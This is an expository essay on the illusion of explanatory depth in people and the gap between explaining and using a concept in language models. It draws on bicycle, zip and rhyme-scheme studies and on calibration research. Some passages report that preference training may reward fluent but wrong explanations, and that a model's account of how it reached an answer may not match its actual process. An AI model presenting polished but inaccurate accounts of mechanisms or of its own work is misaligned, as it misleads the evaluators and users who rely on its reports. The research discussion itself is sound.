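# Fluent explanation without mechanistic understanding in language models and their human evaluators

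## What the question is and the terms it needs

People often rate their understanding of how something works higher before they try to explain it than after. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, an adult who has ridden a bicycle since childhood will probably say without hesitation that the rider pushes the pedals, the pedals move the chain, and the chain turns the wheel. But when someone asks which wheel, what the chain runs around, and why the bicycle keeps rolling when the feet stop, the adult may find they have much less to say than they thought.

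A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text in response to text. Asked how a bicycle works, it correctly explains in several orderly paragraphs that the pedals turn a toothed ring, a chain carries the pull to a smaller toothed wheel at the rear hub, a ratchet in the hub lets the wheel run on when the pedals stop, and the gears trade force against distance. If a person gave this answer, most listeners would assume they could also find out why the pedals are spinning freely, or sketch the machine with the chain in the right place. We need an argument before assuming the same of a model. The first question is whether a model can describe a mechanism fluently without being able to predict, draw, repair or apply it. The second is whether, if so, the people who judge the description would notice, given that they tend to overrate their own understanding. Fluency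 here means how smooth, well organised and confident a text reads, whether or not it is right.

### Four things to measure

The word "understanding" covers several things that researchers measure in different ways, and a writer can easily switch between them mid-argument without noticing.

A self-rating is a person's answer to the question "how well do you understand this?", usually a number on a scale. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) treats understanding as the ability to draw correct inferences about a thing, including inferences about what would happen if something were different. The sense of understanding is a feeling that often accompanies this ability, but either can occur without the other. A self-rating records the feeling, so it can misrepresent the ability. A model will also output a number if asked, but it generates that number as it generates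 its other text, and only an experiment can show whether the number correlates with anything else the model does.

Graders can mark an explanation for truth and completeness and, separately, for how well it reads. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) draws a finer distinction, between coherence and grounding. An explanation is coherent if its steps follow from one another, which a reader can check without knowing anything about bicycles. It is grounded if it names the real causes, so that it correctly predicts what an intervention would change. To check grounding, a reader has to examine a bicycle or already know about bicycles.

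A use task, such as classifying a new case, predicting an outcome, drawing a part or fixing a fault, needs the content of an explanation. For example, a person might be asked whether pedalling gets easier or harder when a mechanic fits a smaller toothed wheel at the back of a bicycle. It gets harder, and each turn of the pedals carries the rider further. Ylikoski counts controlling a thing, predicting its behaviour and explaining it as ways of showing that one understands it. All of them come in degrees. Other things being equal, the more kinds of failure a person can repair, the better that person understands the machine. A good mechanic may have the practical or predictive ability without being able to put it into words, so a poor explanation does not by itself prove a lack of understanding.

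That leaves the process that produced the answer, in a head or in a network. Two students can write the same correct sentence about gears, one from memory and the other by working it out. Ylikoski would not make the process part of the concept of understanding. We judge whether people understand by what they can do, and if we ask about their inner model of a bicycle at all, we judge that by its results too. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, hold that the process matters more for language models. Their example is a doctor who consults a model about an unusual case. The model's past success rate helps little, because the doctor would need to know which past cases resemble this one. That depends on the causes of the disease, which the doctor is trying to find out. On their view, only something that persists inside the model from case to case could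 justify trusting it in a new case.

The positions conflict less than they appear to. A varied enough set of use tasks would reveal most of the errors a faulty process causes. But nobody can set every task, and inspecting the process is one way to guess how the model would do on the rest.

### Three gaps

Each of the gaps that people describe as "explaining without understanding" compares a different pair of these measurements.

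People rate their own understanding more highly than their explanations justify. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes this illusion as a belief that one can explain a phenomenon in more depth, typically in more layers of mechanistic detail, than one actually can. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, observes that people are often unaware of the gaps in their understanding until they try to explain. Researchers cannot subtract the quality of an explanation from a self-rating, because the two have no common unit, so the standard experiment has people rate their understanding before and after they try to explain and measures the drop.

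In models, the alleged gap is between explaining an idea and using it. In the best-known example, from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), a model correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then failed to write lines that rhymed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likens this to a "knowing-doing gap". In this report, "explanation-use gap" means that a model performs worse on tasks that require using an idea than its correct explanation of that idea would suggest.

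That definition depends heavily on the phrase "would lead one to expect", which requires a standard for how well someone who has correctly explained a rhyme scheme should then follow it. The standard comes from people, and if people who explain something correctly also make mistakes when applying it, part of the gap results from expecting too much. The example is also limited because a rhyme scheme is a rule and has no parts that act on one another, so failing to follow one is at best indirect evidence about understanding a mechanism such as a bicycle. The mismatch can also be reversed, as Chacón Sartori shows in describing systems that choose effective actions but misidentify why they work, like a cook whose bread always rises but who is wrong about the reason.

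A self-explanation is a model's account of how it reached its own answer, as opposed to its account of something in the world. This account may not match the process that produced the answer. Suppose a model has added 36 and 59, and a user asks how. The model describes the school method of adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens. That method is sound, but checking the arithmetic can't show whether the network used it.

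Not everyone regards this mismatch as a failing. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence (2026)* argues that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that would make the answer make sense, rather than a trace of internal events, and that a model can supply such reasons, apparently much as people do. That seems right for a user who wants to learn addition, but it is less reassuring for someone who reads the explanation to decide whether the model's method will work on the next sum.

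Evidence about one of these gaps transfers poorly to the others. A model that gives a false account of how it adds may still add perfectly and explain addition well. A model that fails to apply a definition has not misreported anything about itself. A person who overestimates how well they understand bicycles falls short when explaining them, whereas a model with an explanation-use gap explains a concept well but fails to apply it.

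### Why explaining may not expose a model

That last contrast determines how to read most of the evidence. Having to explain something exposes what people don't know. A cyclist who doesn't know where a bicycle's chain goes will get stuck when asked to describe it. Language models are good at producing explanations, so asking a model to explain something may not reveal what it doesn't know.

One cause that Keil has proposed for the human illusion, as Ylikoski reports, is that people rarely give explanations, so they have little record of past successes and failures to judge themselves by. Another proposed cause is that people mistake what they can work out by looking at an object for what they already know. A bicycle's workings seem familiar while the rider is looking at it, and the illusion weakens once the rider has to manage without it. A language model's situation is nearly the reverse,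 since it has learned from a vast stock of written explanations and can continue one without an object in view.

Queloz and Beckmann argue that a good explanation from a person counts for so much because in people the capacities to carry out a task, explain it, predict outcomes, spot errors and reason about alternatives tend to go together, imperfectly but well enough to rely on. The principles someone cites in an explanation normally guide that person's own performance too. A teacher who hears a good explanation can therefore reasonably expect competent work, and the saying "if you can't explain it, you don't really understand it" works tolerably well in the classroom. In a language model, separate internal machinery may support each capacity. Queloz and Beckmann therefore expect that a model will more readily have some of these capacities without the others, and they think that whether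 it can apply what it explains should be tested in each case.

One could object that human minds are patchworks too. Psychologists have long described the mind as a collection of partly independent processes, and the illusion of explanatory depth is a sign that ordinary knowledge is fragmentary. Queloz and Beckmann accept the point, but reply that internal coordination and outside aids such as pen and paper have unified people enough for the capacities to occur together reliably and the inference to work. Language models are not yet unified to the same extent. The difference is one of degree, and better training could narrow it.

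None of this shows that models lack understanding. When a model explains something badly, the explanation exposes its ignorance just as it would a person's. But a good explanation, which is strong evidence that a person understands, may be weaker evidence that a model does. Evaluators therefore need use tasks to test for understanding in models, where they could ask a person for an explanation.

### What "how does it work?" asks for

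No one can grade an explanation or a self-rating without knowing what the question was. Mechanistic understanding is knowing how a thing's parts cause a result well enough to predict what happens when a part changes. Functional understanding is knowing what a thing is for and how to operate it, without knowing how its parts produce the result. Television viewers have a functional understanding of the remote control, but very few have a mechanistic understanding of it.

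*Causal reasoning without mechanism* collects several of psychologists' definitions of a mechanism. In one, by Park and Sloman, a mechanism is a set of causes, enablers, disablers and preventers that take part in producing an effect over time. On a bicycle, the push on the pedal would be a cause, an intact chain an enabler and a jammed brake a preventer. In another, by Lombrozo, a mechanism goes beyond identifying the cause and shows how the cause brought about the effect. Saying that pedalling makes a bicycle go identifies the cause, and tracing the path from the pedal through the chain to the rear wheel begins to describe the mechanism.

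Ordinary English does not distinguish between asking how to operate something and asking how its parts work. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, give the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" An answer about short-range radio waves would be true but useless, because the person wants to know which button to press. Zemla and Corral suggest that people who rate their own understanding may unknowingly replace a hard question about parts with an easier one about operation. This usually does no harm, since a partial understanding is enough to ride a bicycle, and even to notice that a loose chain is stopping it from moving.

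Some things allow only one reading of the question "how does it work?" A volcano has no purpose, so the question can hardly be about what it is for. People rarely understand a man-made object's mechanism better than its function. Zemla and Corral give one exception, the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device whose exact purpose remains unknown even as imaging reveals more of its parts.

The ambiguity matters for the human gap because a rating can change when the question changes. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, note that a person can describe a device by its functions, consequences and overall appearance, or by its components and the causal relations among them. If the instructions do not specify which, a participant may first rate one kind of knowledge and then have to explain the other. Part of the later drop in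 ratings would then come from rating a different kind of knowledge, and only the rest from having overestimated the same kind.

The same problem arises in tests of models. An answer about pedalling, steering and braking fully answers the functional version of the question. A grader who had the mechanism in mind should mark it down, but a hurried one may credit it with explaining the parts when it didn't. People and models can be compared fairly only if both are asked the same version of the question.

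### How models learn to explain, and who judges them

A language model starts as a network of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This stage, called pretraining, gives the network its command of language and much of its information, but does not yet make it an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model at this stage. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model correctly names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and an international convention on plant varieties.

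A second stage, post-training, turns this text-continuer into a model that answers questions. Anthropic (2026) says that Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, was pretrained on large datasets to acquire language capabilities, then underwent substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant. Human judgement has traditionally entered post-training through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences, typically by showing someone two answers to the same request and asking which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

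The people making those choices are evaluators, a term used here for anyone who judges a model's output in order to grade it, train the model or decide whether to rely on the output. If an evaluator compares two explanations of a bicycle's gears, one correct and one slightly wrong but better written, and cannot see the mistake, they choose the better-written one. The reward model learns from that choice, and training then favours similar answers. Chacón Sartori describes this worry using the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and simple, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. Training on what people find compelling rewards lovely explanations directly, but it rewards likely ones only to the extent that people can recognise them.

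How much this matters in current models is less certain than it was a few years ago. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, and as only one part of modern post-training. Developers also use rewards that don't depend on anyone's opinion of an answer. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data (2025)* describes rule-based functions that compare a model's output with a reference answer. Such rules work for a sum, or a prediction about which way a wheel will turn, but much less well for a free-form explanation, because there are many good ways to explain a bicycle and a rule cannot easily tell them from the bad ones. Human judgement therefore remains hardest to replace for explanations. However a model is trained, a person who reads its answer and decides whether to act on it is still an evaluator, often without a reference answer.

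## Rating one's understanding before and after explaining

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth and devised its standard test in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). The test measures how far people's ratings of their own understanding drop after they explain how something works, and nobody grades the explanations.

### The original experiment

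*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the early steps of Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. Participants first learned to use a 1-to-7 scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. On such a scale, someone who knows only that a zip closes a jacket belongs near 1. Participants then rated their understanding of 48 items, including a zip and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote step-by-step explanations in which each step had to cause the next.

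The later steps give participants more and more reason to revise their first rating. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, who repeated the procedure with their own materials, had participants re-rate their understanding after each step. Participants did this first right after explaining the device, then again after a diagnostic question that only someone who knew the mechanism could answer. For a manual air pump, the question was how pulling the handle brings air into the chamber. Participants then read a short expert account and re-rated their earlier understanding in light of it. Finally, they rated their current understanding. This last rating should rise if they have learned something, so it helps show whether participants are reporting their understanding or just growing more discouraged during the session.

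People rated their understanding lower after explaining. Gaviria and Corredor report that Johnson and colleagues later calculated an effect size, Cohen's d, of 0.49 from the paper's second and third studies. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average later rating would be at about the 31st percentile of the earlier ones. This is a moderate drop, and many people's ratings changed little or not at all.

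To check whether people overrate everything they know or mechanisms in particular, Rozenblit and Keil also ran versions of the test on facts such as national capitals, narratives such as film plots, and procedures such as cooking pasta. Ratings fell most for mechanisms. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's summary, ratings did not drop for procedures and dropped much less for facts and narratives than for mechanisms.

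Several differences between recipes and machines could produce this result. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, a study of whether feeling powerful affects the illusion, points out that a procedure usually has a clear end state and an explanation usually doesn't. For example, a pasta recipe ends when the pasta is cooked, but one can always ask another question about how a zip works. People also carry out procedures more often than they give explanations.

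The same study distinguishes the illusion from ordinary overconfidence. Overconfidence is a gap between what people believe about their performance and an outside criterion, such as a judge's score, whereas the illusion is a change in what people believe. A fall from 5 to 4 shows that someone has reconsidered, but not that 4 is correct or even that 5 was too high. Lawson (2006) noted this reliance on self-ratings and had people draw bicycles instead.

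### Why the first rating might be too high

Rozenblit and Keil found some support for the idea that people mistake what they can see for what they know. People's first ratings of how well they understood a device had a strong positive correlation with its ratio of visible to hidden parts. But Zemla and Corral point out that devices with mostly visible parts also tend to have fewer parts. People may rate their understanding of a bicycle higher than their understanding of a television because a bicycle's parts are in view or because it is easier to understand, and the correlation doesn't show which.

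Another suggestion is that people confuse levels of description. Somebody who knows that a can opener cuts round the lid may think they know how the wheel, blade and handles do it. Gaviria and Corredor describe the broader account behind this idea, in which people have rough theories of how kinds of things work and mistake recognising the general pattern for being able to supply the details. A person who knows that greenhouse gases warm the planet may think they could explain the mechanism, until someone asks what the gases do to infrared light.

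This cannot be the whole cause, because the illusion varies in ways that rough theories do not predict. Gaviria and Corredor cite a finding by Fisher and Keil that graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics in the field they had studied, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. If vague general theories were the only cause, a physics degree should have reduced overestimation about thermodynamics. Perhaps graduates rate what they once knew, or what they feel they ought to know.

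Mills and Keil (2004) also found the illusion in children. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports that these children, like adults, did not seem to overrate their knowledge of procedures. A university education therefore can't be the original cause of the illusion, though it may shape which topics people overrate.

### Asking about the parts from the start

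Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested 83 undergraduates to find out how much of the drop in ratings comes from an ambiguous question. In half the conditions, the first rating used Rozenblit and Keil's original wording. In the other half, participants were told to rate how deeply they understood the physical and mechanical workings of each device. Everyone then explained a zip and a manual air pump.

The mechanical wording made the drop smaller, with a d of 0.60 for the two devices together. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz conclude that it eliminated the illusion for the air pump and reduced it for the zip. But the combined analysis counts each person's two devices as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than a sample of 83 people justifies. For the zip alone, the difference between wordings was not statistically significant in the groups that had only described its appearance beforehand.

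In a second manipulation in the same experiment, some participants first listed things similar to the device and worked through the similarities and differences. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz expected this to deepen the explanations and keep the later ratings higher, but the ratings dropped more. Participants may have realized from the comparisons how much there was to explain and so judged themselves by a stricter standard, or they may simply have found the extra task hard. No independent judge scored the explanations, so it is unknown whether they improved while the ratings fell.

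Zemla and Corral report that Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for natural phenomena, which have no function to confuse with their mechanism. The illusion seemed somewhat larger for devices, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance, and Rozenblit and Keil called confusing function with mechanism a small factor. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz think this confusion explains much more of the illusion. An experiment by Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla (2010) gives them some support. Ratings of understanding dropped less when people were asked how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work than when they were asked how a ballpoint pen works.

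Zemla and Corral showed 329 undergraduates pictures of 41 devices and asked them to rate how well they understood how each one worked, without asking for any explanations. Half saw the device whole, and half saw it with its parts exposed, such as a car with its bonnet open or a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed ones. Ratings were lower with the parts exposed for every device except a spray bottle. This result fits poorly with the idea that visible parts inflate ratings.

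The pictures could have worked by showing people parts they didn't recognise. In a second experiment, with 381 undergraduates, Zemla and Corral therefore used no pictures and paired each device with an unrelated true-or-false statement. Some statements were about functions, such as what alarm clocks are for, and others were about mechanisms, such as how scars heal. Ratings averaged 4.84 among people who judged statements about mechanisms, 5.10 among those who judged statements about functions, and 5.11 among those who judged none. The similarity of the last two figures suggests that people think about function by default, although Zemla and Corral warn against reading much into the lack of a difference. The statements about mechanisms were also harder, so they may have lowered people's confidence in general.

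Rozenblit and Keil trained their participants with examples of what deep understanding meant, and Zemla and Corral note that any confusion about the question that remains after such training is itself a mistake in self-assessment. Someone who has learned that 7 means knowing the mechanism, and who then gives a 6 for knowing what the thing does, has overrated their mechanistic understanding. The wording studies therefore reduce the estimated size of the illusion and identify one way it arises, but they don't show that it is only an accident of wording, or that people who answer the right question rate themselves accurately.

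### Explaining something else

The usual explanation for the drop in ratings is that explaining how a zip works shows people the gaps in what they know about zips. Meyers and colleagues tested this by having participants explain one item and then re-rate their understanding of all six. If the usual explanation is right, participants who explained the zip should lower their rating for it, while their rating for the helicopter, which they didn't explain, should stay about the same.

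In the first experiment, 240 people recruited online rated their understanding of six devices, explained one, and then rated all six again. Ratings fell for all six, including the five they had not explained. The second experiment added a group who typed a description of a bedroom instead of explaining a device. Before the first rating, all participants were also told that understanding meant being able to describe a continuous causal chain from start to finish. The third experiment replaced four of the devices with snow, earthquakes, trade with China and legal immigration.

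| Experiment in Meyers and colleagues | What the ratings concern | First rating | Second rating | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The device explained | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| 1 | The other devices | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| 2 | The device explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| 2 | The other devices | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| 2 | All devices, after copying text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| 3 | The topic explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
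| 3 | The other topics | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| 3 | All topics, after copying text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

People rate their understanding slightly lower the second time, even when they do nothing relevant in between. In the second experiment, this effect accounts for about half of the drop for the explained device. In the third, the rating of the explained topic fell only 0.06 points further than ratings in the copying group, while ratings of the other topics fell 0.27 points further. Meyers and colleagues caution against concluding that explaining one thing lowers ratings of others more than ratings of the thing itself, because the pattern varied by item. In the third experiment, people who explained speedometers or snow rated their understanding of that topic higher afterwards and their understanding of everything else lower.

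Meyers and colleagues offer two models of why ratings fall after explaining. In one, people hold many separate illusions, and failing to explain one thing makes them feel ignorant about the rest. In the other, people are just overconfident in general, and any failed explanation reduces that overconfidence. The models differ on whether some kinds of knowledge are immune. Procedures seemed immune in the older work, where people's ratings of how well they understood making chocolate chip cookies held up after they explained it. But in an unpublished manuscript from 2015, Roeder and Nelson found that explaining how to boil an egg lowered ratings of other topics about as much as explaining a harder topic did, even though boiling an egg seems unlikely to expose a gap in people's knowledge. Roeder and Nelson had no group that explained nothing, so some of the drop may come from asking people to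 rate their understanding twice.

Asking twice may lower ratings because participants take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high. Meyers and colleagues also cite research in which people's answers to subjective questions tended to start high and then fall. Earlier versions of the experiment with comparison groups had usually found no drop when people did not explain, so the small drop here may be partly due to this design, in which participants re-rated all six items. Dropout was also uneven: in the third experiment, 119 people finished the explanation task and 145 finished the copying task, and those who stayed to explain may have been more reflective. Meyers and colleagues reply that the third experiment had more uneven dropout than the second but smaller effects.

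The drop in ratings still holds, but the usual interpretation of it is doubtful. Trying to explain one thing makes people more modest about other things too, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much they had misjudged their understanding of the thing they tried to explain.

### Regression to the mean and differences between people

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that regression to the mean accounts for part of a related finding, the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which most non-experts overestimate their skills. How much it accounts for is debated. Regression happens because chance affects every rating. Chance probably raised an unusually high rating, so the same person will probably give a lower one next time.

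Regression to the mean cannot lower the group's average rating as long as the researchers chose the test items without looking at the ratings, but it can easily make the most confident people appear to have the largest illusions of understanding. Suppose the average rating is μ and the correlation between two ratings by the same people is r. If nothing real changes and the ratings keep the same average and spread, the rating of a person who first gives x should change on average by −(1 − r)(x − μ). With an average of 4 and a correlation of 0.7, someone who starts at 6 falls by 0.6 on average, and someone who starts at 2 rises by 0.6. These changes cancel out across the whole group.

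For that reason, findings about who is most prone to the illusion need care, and they are also inconsistent. Several studies use the cognitive reflection test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. For example, if soup and crackers cost $4.50 together and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers, most people first think the crackers cost 50 cents, but they cost 25. Gaviria and Corredor report that Fernbach and colleagues found a smaller illusion about commercial products among people who scored well on this test. Zemla and Corral found that high scorers gave lower ratings of their own understanding in the experiment with pictures, but not in the one with true-or-false statements. Working memory followed the same pattern. People who said they enjoyed hard thinking gave higher ratings in the second experiment only, the opposite of what Zemla and Corral had expected.

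Gaviria and Corredor had previously found a larger illusion for topics that people think they ought to understand. In their 2024 experiment, 255 students in Colombia rated their understanding of events in national history, some while holding dot patterns and syllables in memory. Neither the social desirability of the knowledge nor the extra mental load had a direct effect on the illusion. A later exploratory analysis linked poor performance on the memory tasks to a larger illusion, but it was chosen after seeing the data, so it suggests a hypothesis and tests it only weakly. These results don't yet allow anyone to identify in advance the people whose ratings should be trusted less.

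### The nearest tests on language models

No published study appears to have taken a language model through the whole procedure of rating its understanding, explaining, and rating again. Work that connects the illusion with language models is usually about the user's understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that a model's tidy advice can leave people feeling that a matter is already clear, and *Overconfidence without Understanding* tested the illusion in 102 students who had received information from a chatbot.

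In the closest experiments on models, researchers ask a model how confident it is that an answer is right, or whether it can do a task. This differs from asking how well it understands a bicycle, but has the advantage that researchers can compare the model's confidence with its actual performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes two ways to make this comparison. Calibration is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Sensitivity is whether its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

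A model can be well calibrated without being sensitive to its own errors, and vice versa. Suppose one model answers 100 questions, attaches 80% confidence to every answer and gets 80 right. Its calibration is perfect, but a user can't tell from its confidence which 20 answers are wrong. Another model gets 50 right, attaching 95% to those and 90% to the rest. It is badly overconfident, yet a user who noticed the pattern could pick out every error. Psychologists express sensitivity relative to how well someone does the task, using a ratio called meta-d′/d′. Here d′ measures how well the answers separate right from wrong, and meta-d′ is the value of d′ that would produce the observed confidence ratings if the person made ideal use of the information behind the answers. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all of that information. According to *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026),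 when Cacioli (2026) separated this efficiency from performance on the task, the models' rankings were fully inverted.

Models are mostly overconfident when asked to state their confidence in words or numbers. *Before You Interpret the Profile* cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that the stated figures fall mainly between 80% and 100%, and another by Dai that they cluster on a few values. If the same pattern held on a 7-point scale, a model would rate almost everything a 6 or a 7. Its ratings could hardly rise after an explanation, and whole-number ratings would hide small changes. The ratings may also carry little information. Clinical questionnaires include checks for respondents who answer without regard to the question, and *Before You Interpret the Profile* notes that none of the earlier confidence studies it reviews screened models' responses in a comparable way.

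Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025, *Memory and Cognition*) compared confidence judgements from people and chatbots. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a review of this field, reports that the models were largely overconfident across several tasks and, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence afterwards based on how they had done. This is the closest model counterpart to the drop in people's self-ratings after explaining, but a model's stated confidence may stay the same after a poor performance that would make a person more modest.

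The same review describes work by Prasad and Nguyen on debates and other multi-turn exchanges, in which leading models started out overconfident and grew even more certain as the exchange went on. Opposing debaters also reported levels of confidence that could not both be justified. *Before You Interpret the Profile* cites a related bias, in which making a choice reinforces a model's initial confidence in it. A model that has just written four paragraphs about gears is in a somewhat similar position, since it has committed to an account. These results give some reason to expect its second rating to hold steady or rise. However, writing an explanation differs from arguing against an opponent, and only the experiment would show whether the rating follows the same pattern.

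*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) comes closer to a design with a judgement before and a judgement after. The researchers withheld a helpful paragraph and asked a model whether it could answer a question without it. In other trials, they gave the model the paragraph, kept only the questions it then got right, and asked whether it could have answered them without the paragraph. They ran the first test on six benchmarks, covering factual recall, law, mathematics and scientific programming, and the second on five of them. A model's overall confidence was a poor guide to its overall performance, but models that were more confident than their peers on one benchmark tended to be more confident on the others. This pattern would be expected if each model had a general tendency towards confidence that depended little on its knowledge of the subject.

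A model's judgement of whether it can do a task should not change when the task is altered without becoming harder or easier. Kale (2026), in *Mirage of Mastery*, tested this with altered but logically coherent versions of tasks and found that models judged feasibility inconsistently. The effect was strongest in science and medicine, where standard problems and jargon are most common. Kale attributes it to memorisation, which would mean that a model's confidence comes partly from familiar wording, much as a person's confidence that they understand how a bicycle works comes from having owned one.

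Other studies, however, suggest that models can assess what they know. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues in which models judged the correctness of their own answers rather well, and learned with training to predict whether they knew an answer. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* tests confidence through the decisions a model makes, which are better evidence than a stated confidence number that affects no decision. It finds that recent leading models can assess how likely they are to know something and make decisions accordingly. This ability varies between factual and reasoning questions, and between multiple-choice and short-answer formats. Some models also act with too much or too little confidence.

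Even an accurate confidence rating need not come from self-knowledge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that a model could give low confidence to any question that looks hard. Its ratings would become more reliable, but another program that had learned which questions look hard could produce equally good ones. Developers can also improve calibration by temperature scaling, which makes a trained model's probabilities less extreme without changing the network itself. The wording of the prompt and quirks of a benchmark can produce apparent self-knowledge too.

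### What a model's second rating would measure

In the human experiment, the second rating is interesting because something has happened to the person in between. They tried to say how a zip works and got stuck, and they remember getting stuck. A model's second rating comes from the same process that produced the explanation, with more text to work from. In symbols, if q is the question, the three steps are:

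- the first rating r₁, drawn from P(rating | q)
- the explanation E, drawn from P(text | q, r₁)
- the second rating r₂, drawn from P(rating | q, r₁, E)

In the last line, the explanation is part of the model's input. If E is smooth and complete, a high rating is a likely continuation whether or not the model could use what E contains. The model may also keep r₂ close to a high r₁ in the same conversation to stay consistent. And if the training text includes people who become more modest when asked the same thing twice, the model may reproduce the drop seen in human ratings by imitating them.

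*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) makes a general version of this argument about a model's explanation of its own answer. The model produces the explanation in another run, and if that run has no access to information about how the first one went, the explanation cannot reflect it. The same argument would apply to a self-rating, since it is also supposed to report on something other than the text itself.

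*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* argues against a sharp distinction between models and people here. It holds that the brain's workings are as hidden from a speaker as a network's are from the model. The comparison applies to ratings to some extent. Meyers and colleagues found that explaining a speedometer changed how well people thought they understood snow, which suggests that people's second ratings, like models', do not simply reflect the gaps they have just found.

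People and models still differ in what the second rating can draw on. A person's rating can draw on the experience of trying and failing to explain how a zip works, which copying out somebody else's account would not provide. In an ordinary language model, the same words in the same order produce the same internal activity, whoever wrote them. A researcher could therefore paste in an explanation from another source, and the model would rate itself as though it had written it. The model's rating can still be informative, because the network computes how probable each word was as it reads, and so might detect signs that its own explanation had taken an unlikely turn. Experiments are needed to find out whether it uses such signs when it rates itself.

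Which number a researcher uses also matters. A model that prints a 6 may have given that 6 a probability of 55% and a 5 a probability of 30%, and a researcher with access to the probabilities can use them to compute an average rating. The researcher can also ignore the rating and use the probability the model gives to its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that stated confidence and confidence derived from token probabilities do not measure the same thing. The probability of an answer is at least easy to define when the answer is one word. An explanation of a bicycle has thousands of acceptable wordings, and a low probability for any one of them may only mean that there were many good ways to put it.

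A rate-explain-rerate study on models would therefore need more comparison groups than the human version. In some runs, the model should copy out irrelevant text between the ratings, as Meyers and colleagues had people do, to measure the effect of asking twice. In others, it should give the second rating in a fresh conversation, or after an explanation containing a deliberate mistake. If the rating fell only when the text sounded hesitant, the model would be responding to fluency. If it fell after a confidently worded explanation that put the chain on the front wheel, the model would at least be checking the explanation's content.

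## Drawing a machine from memory and predicting how it moves

In *The science of cycology* (2006), the psychologist Rebecca Lawson tested people's knowledge of bicycles directly, using drawings and multiple-choice questions, which can be marked right or wrong, unlike self-ratings. Participants first rated how well they knew how bicycles work, from 1 to 7. They then added the missing parts of the frame, the pedals and the chain to an unfinished sketch. Next, they answered three multiple-choice questions, one each about the frame, the pedals and the chain, by choosing which of four pictures showed that part in its usual place. Finally, they rated their knowledge again. The whole test took five to ten minutes.

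Lawson counted only mistakes that would have seriously impaired the bicycle. A frame error was a bar joining the front wheel to the back wheel, which would prevent the front wheel from swiveling to steer. A pedal error was putting the pedals anywhere except between the wheels and inside the loop of the chain. Pedals attached to the frame away from the chain turn nothing, and pedals fixed to the middle of a wheel drive that wheel directly, as on a child's tricycle, so the chain does nothing. A chain error was any chain that did not run around the pedals and the back wheel. Most people who made this error looped the chain around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

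| Lawson's participants | At least one error, drawing | At least one error, choosing | Chain error, drawing | Chain error, choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 non-experts | 44% | 40% | 36% | 28% |
| 94 non-experts told to think about function | 60% | 55% | 50% | 43% |
| 68 cycling experts | 9% | 13% | 6% | 9% |
| 58 non-experts with a real bicycle in view | 16% | 12% | 12% | 5% |

The non-experts were mostly psychology students, prospective students and their parents. Few cycled regularly, but almost all had learned to ride, and nearly half owned a bicycle.

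### What Lawson's controls rule out

Poor drawing skill and Lawson's misreading of drawings are unlikely to explain most of the errors, because people made almost as many when they chose a picture instead of drawing one. Frame errors were more common in the choices than in the drawings, at 26% against 12% in the first group. In an earlier account of the work, Lawson explains that many people were so unsure of the frame that they left it out of their drawing, and she did not count omissions as errors.

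Lawson used the second group to test whether people had been concentrating on making a nice picture. She told them that she didn't care about their drawing and wanted them to think about what the pedals and chain do and how a bicycle steers. They made more errors than the first group, but probably not because the hint confused them. Women made about three times as many errors as men in both groups, for reasons Lawson could not establish, and the second group had a much larger share of women. With the first group's mix of men and women, about 52% of the second group would have made a drawing error, so the hint clearly didn't help.

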